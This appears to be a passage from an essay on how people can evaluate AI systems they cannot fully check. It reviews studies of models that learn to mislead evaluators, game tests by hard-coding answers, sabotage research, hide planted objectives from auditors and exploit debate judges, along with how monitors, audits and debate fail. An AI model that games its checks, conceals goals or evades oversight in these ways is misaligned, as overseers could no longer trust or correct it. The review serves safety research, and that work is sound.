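After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. In one condition, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

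When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded, not how capable the models were. Evaluators with hours to spare might have done much better, but the experiment is still good evidence that an AI can get better at passing people's checks without getting better at the task, even when nobody has told it to deceive them. Nature doesn't adapt to the physicists who study it, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI that learns from reviewers' corrections will tend to keep the errors they miss.

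*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) directly studied gaps in ability, but with AI models on both sides. In its games, an overseer tried to identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a hidden flaw in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. The study measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven.

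With a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with hidden flaws and 9.4% in the escape game. These estimates assume the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. Even the debate figure isn't encouraging, since a judge could pick the right side half the time by tossing a coin.

The effect of greater ability varied from game to game. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. When one model planted a hidden flaw and another looked for it, greater ability helped the first model more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better. So the results don't support a general rule that overseers fall behind as AI improves. They also come from short games between models in which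 the overseers knew there might be something to catch.

An AI can also argue for its claims while people are judging them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than did debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Its advantage was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

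The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. An evaluator who asks a superhuman AI to defend its answer may therefore become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

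But in these experiments the experts did the persuading, and the listeners were ordinary survey participants. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so specialists judging claims in their own field may be harder to sway. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't help an evaluator who had to decide soon after hearing the AI's arguments.

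An AI's errors can become harder to catch as it gets more accurate, even if it persuades no one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets more often than common ones. A reviewer who has read 99 correct answers may therefore be less likely to notice that the hundredth is wrong.

Another limitation of all the experiments on spotting errors is that someone has to know the right answers. Wen and colleagues could measure mistakes because other people had prepared the answers without a time limit. Nobody can prepare reliable answers to questions on which a system is better than everyone. Even in the second round of First Proof, the list of errors contains only those the referees found, so a proof counts as correct if all of them missed its flaws.

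### Copying, altering and inspecting an AI

Evaluators can run copies of an AI thousands of times, change one word of a question, or train the system again with some of the data removed, whereas physicists can't rerun the history of the universe with a different law of gravity. Evaluators can find out within hours whether a classifier succeeds by relying on a tag in the corner of a photograph. Darwin would have needed years of breeding to test an idea about heredity as thoroughly.

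However, this advantage depends on which changes people think to make. Looking inside a system can partly get around the problem. For example, the researchers' method exposed the photograph tags without anyone having to suspect them first. Such lucky discoveries still require people to recognize the relevant feature when they see it.

Methods for examining a model's internal activity have also done well on artificial problems and badly on more natural ones. In earlier work, researchers deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. A simple probe of the model's internal activity separated flawed programs from sound ones, scoring 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the model they had trained for approval, and it did little better than chance. That model's flaws were a by-product of ordinary training, as most flaws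 in real systems are.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods that read a small model's internal activity to decide when to use a person's answer instead of the model's. None consistently beat relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall. These methods also need access to a model's internals, which most outside researchers don't have for the leading systems.

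Being able to rerun everything hasn't been enough for human auditors either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors had full records of research projects and could run experiments, but they did little better than chance at telling which projects a researcher had deliberately sabotaged. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor identified the flaw even partly. Unlike most studies, this one scored suspecting that something was wrong separately from identifying what it was.

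### Knowing only the type of a rival

Evaluators may not have to describe a rival explanation in detail. Pfungst's test of Clever Hans covered every signal that depends on the questioner's knowledge, including signals nobody had thought of, so he didn't need to know whether the horse was responding to sounds, smells or movements. In this respect evaluators are better off than Darwin, who needed a theory of heredity, not just the knowledge that another kind was possible.

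This works when a single test can rule out a whole type of explanation and somebody can look up the answers afterwards. If nobody can ever check an AI's answers, evaluators who ask it questions they can't answer won't learn whether the AI can.

They can also make their list of types complete by definition, since either the AI is reliable in general or it isn't. Lipton made the same move, and it still leaves the probabilities to settle. In the earlier example, reliability had a prior probability of 0.6, the known shortcut 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. If the evaluators merge the last two into "not reliable", it gets 0.4, and the list has no gaps. They then need the probability that an unreliable AI would have this record:

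P(E | not reliable) = (0.05 × 0.3 + c × 0.1) / 0.4.

If c is 0, this comes to 0.0375 and the probability of reliability is 97.3%. If c is 0.9, it comes to 0.2625 and the probability is 83.7%. Both results are the same as before. The list no longer includes the catch-all, but the evaluators' ignorance about it is now part of a number that looks more definite.

Dividing the possible explanations more finely, into types such as leaked answers, cues in the questions and imitation of people, would help if evaluators knew how often each type explained the success of past systems. They could estimate this from cases that people have investigated, but a type that nobody has discovered would have a count of zero. Evaluators could also know the right type and still think it unlikely. The Clever Hans commission considered unintentional signals but believed it had ruled out the kinds then known.

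Some types of rival, such as copying from a complete reference work, need no further attention because they leave the unchecked claims true. Such harmless rivals become scarcer as the questions move beyond human knowledge. No reference work answers those questions, and an AI that imitates people will be right only as often as people would guess correctly. A system with a narrow method that happens to suit the unchecked questions would still be harmless. But an evaluator used to harmless shortcuts on ordinary questions shouldn't expect the same proportion of them on superhuman ones.

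### Recognizing an explanation

People can often recognize an explanation they failed to think of, as students and advisers did in the Oklahoma experiments when a computer suggested majors. If this holds for AI, evaluators could just judge explanations that another person or another AI proposes.

The air conditioner example is a reason for doubt, because people who lack the background facts may see the right idea and reject it. On Stanford's reading, this happened to Darwin when Galton explained the common-cause theory to him. People can also fail to recognize the right idea when they know all the relevant concepts.

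In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), more than 420 people answered questions that an AI also answered. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 where the AI was wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. People had mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and had not become much better at catching its mistakes.

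Shi and colleagues ran a study with 3,957 questions and 416 people. When an AI model was wrong, groups of three who worked without help voted for the right answer 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw up to three of the AI's candidate answers, with reasons for each, did so only 20.6% of the time. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so other factors may account for part of the difference.

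When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose an answer from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the sets of questions. Choosing at random from three answers would have been right about a third of the time. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the AI's preference, so people weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer probably appealed to them for some of the same reasons it appealed to the AI.

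These participants were online workers, and specialists might recognize more. But without help the participants were nearly as accurate as the AI overall (62.5% against 65.3%), and people much less capable than an AI would presumably find its mistakes harder to recognize. Both studies also asked people to recognize the right answer to a question. Neither tested whether they would recognize the right explanation of an AI's success if they saw it beside the obvious one.

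## Methods for finding the explanations that evaluators miss

Nobody can count the explanations that evaluators have missed for a real AI system, because nobody has the full list. But researchers can build a flaw into a system and see whether evaluators find it without being told about it.

### Audits with planted flaws

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automatic judge that scores answers roughly as people would. The researchers taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began exploiting other errors it had been taught about, without further training.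 The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective.

Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried prompts that might lead the model to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

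Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The training data also included documents describing the errors, so a team with the data could read about the flaw in plain language, which is unlikely to be possible when a flaw arises by accident.

### Automated auditors

AI systems can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an AI investigator found the objective from Marks's exercise in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Many of the parallel runs therefore probably repeated each other's ideas, or the pooling step failed to pick out the right one.

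*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The most useful extra tool, which had another AI write varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one would probably do better.

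Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing to it.

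The investigator often had the evidence and still missed the explanation. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The investigator read summaries that described this directly and mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to come up with the right one.

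Some of the summaries narrowed the search. They came from an automated auditing program that mostly tries scenarios in which a model could commit serious sabotage. Investigators who read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who didn't, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. People in the Oklahoma experiments behaved similarly after someone suggested that the mystery place was a dump.

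People still seem to add something to automated auditing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor had already produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, while the automated auditor's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor had usually flagged the conversations in which the other two committed sabotage, but lost them among thousands of others when it summarized the results. The human found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. However, the human auditor knew to look for sabotage, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to hide it.

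### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws let researchers estimate what an audit misses. Another of Anthropic's automated auditors found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Suppose it also found 14 flaws that nobody had planted. If it catches unplanted flaws at the same 70% rate, there were about 20 in total and it missed about six.

But auditors probably find planted flaws and natural flaws at different rates. Somebody had to think of each planted flaw, so none can depend on an idea nobody has had. Planted flaws also usually come from a short burst of extra training on one topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity, so natural flaws may be harder to see. Auditors in these exercises also know there is something to find, while an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real model has to decide when to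 stop looking.

So a poor result on a test with planted flaws is more informative than a good one. If a team misses half of the flaws its colleagues thought of, it will probably miss at least half of those nobody thought of. Finding every planted flaw shows only that the team can find the kinds of flaws somebody could describe in advance.

Routine audits can be narrower still. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits for four chosen behaviours in 16 scenarios, with 20 conversations per scenario and another AI as the judge. The audits measure how often each behaviour occurs, but they don't show whether the model has other kinds of fault.

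An open-ended search can find more kinds of fault, but it produces examples rather than reliable estimates of how often each fault occurs. Anthropic warns that its searches look for failures and adapt the scenarios to particular models. If one model fails more often than another, the researchers may just have found a scenario that makes that model fail. After security incidents involving its models in the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most worrying behaviours before release "remains challenging".

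### AI critics and debate

Evaluators can ask a second AI to list possible faults in an AI's answers instead of searching for flaws themselves. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's code, and reported that people who used it did better than people without help 60% of the time. CriticGPT's training also relied on planted flaws, in this case bugs that people had inserted into code.

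In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested this with 507 people. The judges first chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for a different statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges chose again. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions.

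| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is modest when guessing would give 50%. The judges in the debates also started well below 50%, while those with an adviser started slightly above it, so part of the improvement after a debate may reflect the judges' low initial accuracy. Voting seems more useful than discussion, since group members' accuracy hardly changed when they talked after the debate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

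*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with an adviser and by 9.9% after a debate. Evaluators who ask one AI to explain its answer are in the same position as the judges who had an adviser.

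Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe recent work in which debaters trained to persuade a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In all these debates, the experimenters supplied both answers. Evaluators who wonder why an AI has a good record start with only one explanation, and somebody has to think of a rival before anyone can argue for it. Debate could still help, because a debater who has to argue that the AI is unreliable has a reason to look for a rival explanation that would undermine the record, even though the good record gives the evaluators no such reason. None of the experimenters measured whether debaters find explanations that the judges and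 experimenters had all missed.

### AI as a source of alternatives

Some philosophers hope that AI can suggest what people fail to imagine. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, reply to Stanford with a proposal based on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into imitation observations, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Ideally, both improve until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

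A generator takes the evidence scientists have and produces many new cases that resemble it without copying it. Spelda and Stritecky hope that some of these will be phenomena that scientists had left out because of the way human minds work. A theory that also accounts for these cases should then be less likely to have an unconceived rival. They acknowledge that generators tend to keep producing the same few types of case, and that scientists have to judge afterwards whether a generated case could really occur.

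A bigger problem is that the generator succeeds when its output resembles what people have already observed. If someone trained it on the photograph collection in which many horse pictures had a text tag in the corner, it would learn to draw horses with tags. Spelda and Stritecky also suggest that generated cases can corroborate an accepted theory, but this is hard to believe because nobody has observed those cases. They are more useful as ideas for tests. Evaluators could ask the source about them and check its answers in some other way.

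Language models can propose explanations as well as cases. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science gets stuck with whatever theories and mathematical tools it happened to adopt early on, and that AI may help it escape. He also raises the objection that an AI that learns from existing human knowledge may only be able to recombine it, which he calls the bootstrap paradox.

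Mabrok's best reply is that existing knowledge includes abandoned ideas that nobody has connected to current problems. One of his examples is a recent theory of how wings produce lift, which uses a nineteenth-century principle of Heinrich Hertz's that the pioneers of aerodynamics could have used. An AI that has learned from the whole scientific literature could look for such connections far more thoroughly than a person. Most of the explanations in the cases about AI tests also relied on a general idea that people already knew but hadn't applied.

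He also argues that AI can take unfashionable ideas seriously because it has no career to protect and no training in a favourite method. This is less convincing, because a model that learns from what scientists write also learns which ideas they dismiss, and developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Mabrok himself warns that AI could make the problem worse by making research within existing theories so productive that nobody wants to leave them. He proposes AI reviewers that challenge a project's basic assumptions, but he doesn't report any experiments with them.

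### Narrow searches that look broad

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that people who search with AI will think they have searched everywhere, a mistake they call the illusion of exploratory breadth. Scientists with AI tools tend to study the hypotheses that the tools are good at testing. The tools produce so many findings that scientists may not notice how many other hypotheses they have stopped considering. Messeri and Crockett do not measure the illusion directly, but people in the Oklahoma experiments made a similar mistake about their own short lists without any AI.

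Several AI systems may not search much more widely than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. We should expect some extra agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

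Different models also produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave many models open-ended requests. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river. Someone who asked ten models for other explanations of an AI's success might likewise get only a few distinct ones.

Similar critics, like scientists with the same training, tend to miss the same explanations, so using several of them adds little. If three critics each have a 20% chance of missing a rival explanation, all three miss it 0.8% of the time when their misses are independent, but 20% of the time when they always miss the same explanations.

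Mixing different models helps somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of seven different AI judges, each with its own persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Evaluators can also bring in different people to search. Anthropic has taken part in an exercise in which AI developers test each other's models, so the people looking for faults didn't build the system. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members differ in training and background.

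### Asking the source for reasons to doubt it

The worry about similar models is greatest if the critic is the source itself, because evaluators would then be relying on the AI's unchecked judgement to decide whether to trust it. Suppose they ask the AI why its 891 right answers might not mean that it is reliable, and it finds no convincing reason. They should expect that reply from a reliable AI, but also from a human simulator, which would give the reasons that they would have thought of themselves. The AI's failure to find a rival explanation is therefore no evidence that there is none.

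A second model trained on the same texts as the source, or on the source's own answers, has a weaker form of the same problem. It may share the source's fault and so be unable to detect it.

But the circularity does no harm when the AI suggests a rival explanation that people can test without relying on the AI. Suppose GPT-5 had suggested that its ten solutions to Erdős problems might already be in the literature. Anyone could have looked for the papers, and the result would have been equally good evidence no matter who suggested the search. Similarly, Pfungst's experiment would have worked just as well if Clever Hans's owner had proposed it.

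Evaluators can consider explanations suggested by almost any AI, but they should be careful about what they conclude when it suggests none. They should also not let the AI that suggested an explanation run or score the test of it. A suggestion that nobody can test is much less useful. If an AI suggests that its answers might be right only where people can check them, evaluators have a new explanation to consider but still don't know how probable it is.

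Suggestions also take up evaluators' limited time. A source that offers 50 far-fetched explanations could keep evaluators busy while they overlook a likely one. They might also take the length of the list as a sign that it is complete.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Evaluators can estimate how many explanations they have missed by having two teams list explanations separately, then counting how many appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

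Suppose that one team finds 20 explanations, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the explanations, then its 20 are two thirds of the total, and the total is 30. In general, for lists of length a and b with m items in common,

estimated total = ab / m.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different explanations, so about five remain unfound.

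The teams together found 25 of an estimated 30 explanations, so we can estimate s, the chance that a search finds a missing explanation, at about 83%. Suppose the evaluators' odds were stuck at 6 to 1 in favour of reliability, and they then tested and ruled out everything the teams found. The odds would rise to 6 to 0.167, or 36 to 1, and the probability of reliability would rise from 85.7% to 97.3%.

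That figure could easily be too high. With lists this short, small differences in overlap change the estimate a lot. If the teams shared 12 explanations, about two would remain unfound, and if they shared eight, more than ten would. Somebody also has to decide whether "it saw the answers" and "the questions leaked" count as the same explanation.

Teams that think alike cause a more serious error. Suppose there are really 140 explanations. Forty are obvious, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The other 100 are hard, and the chance is only 10%. Each team can then expect to find 20 obvious explanations and 10 hard ones. They will have about 10 obvious explanations in common but only one hard one. The estimated total is

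30 × 30 / 11 = 82,

so the teams would think that about 33 explanations remain unfound, when the real number is 91. Like Mehle's estimate for car faults, this one also leaves out any explanations that neither team could ever think of.

Two copies of the same AI would be an extreme case. If each lists 20 explanations and 19 are the same, the estimated total is 21, so they seem to have found everything. Teams should therefore be as different as possible, and evaluators should treat the estimated number of unfound explanations as a minimum. But if the teams deliberately look in different places, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. The method also counts explanations but doesn't measure how plausible they are, so the five that remain could all be negligible or could include a true one.

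### Listing doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways, and AI companies have begun to write similar documents. In the early 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh developed a method for writing safety cases called eliminative argumentation. The writers list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim and then try to eliminate each one with evidence.

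The doubts can concern the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose that evaluators claim the AI's 100 unchecked answers are nearly all right:

- The claim could be false because the AI can only rework what people already know.
- The evidence could be faulty because some of the 900 answers were checked against a source that the AI had also used.
- The inference could fail because the unchecked questions are harder than the checked ones.

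The result is a record of the doubts that the evaluators have removed and those that remain. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number removed out of the number listed, for example 18 out of 20. This shows readers where the argument is weak, but it is a poor guide to how safe the system is. A careless team that lists three doubts and removes them all scores 3 out of 3, which looks better than 18 out of 20.

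Eliminative argumentation allows for doubts that nobody has listed. One of its standard examples is the claim that a light will turn on when somebody presses the switch. People making this argument might rule out a broken bulb, a power cut and a faulty connection. They then have to add a separate doubt, that ruling out these three may not be enough because the light could fail for a reason they haven't identified. They must give evidence against this doubt or leave it unresolved.

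Evaluators can't rule out a missed explanation as they would a broken bulb, because they have nothing specific to test. They can only give evidence that they searched well, such as how many planted flaws the team found, how much two separate lists of explanations overlapped, and who was looking. This evidence has the weaknesses already described, so an honest safety case would usually leave some doubt.

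Anthropic's risk reports have some features of this approach. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) made three claims about the model, including that it is not very good at deception on complex tasks. Under each claim, Anthropic asked whether deception could be distorting the evidence. Deception would be a rival explanation of the model's test results that undermines the claim, and Anthropic had to consider it separately for every claim.

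Another risk report from Anthropic describes six ways a misaligned model could cause harm, such as by hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. A section on "Other pathways" follows, and a later section covers observations that could change the assessment. The six named pathways take up about nine pages and "Other pathways" about one. Such a short section can make the unlisted dangers seem unlikely, much as people in the fault-tree experiments assigned too few cases to "all other problems". The proportion may still be right, since there is less to say about dangers that nobody has described.
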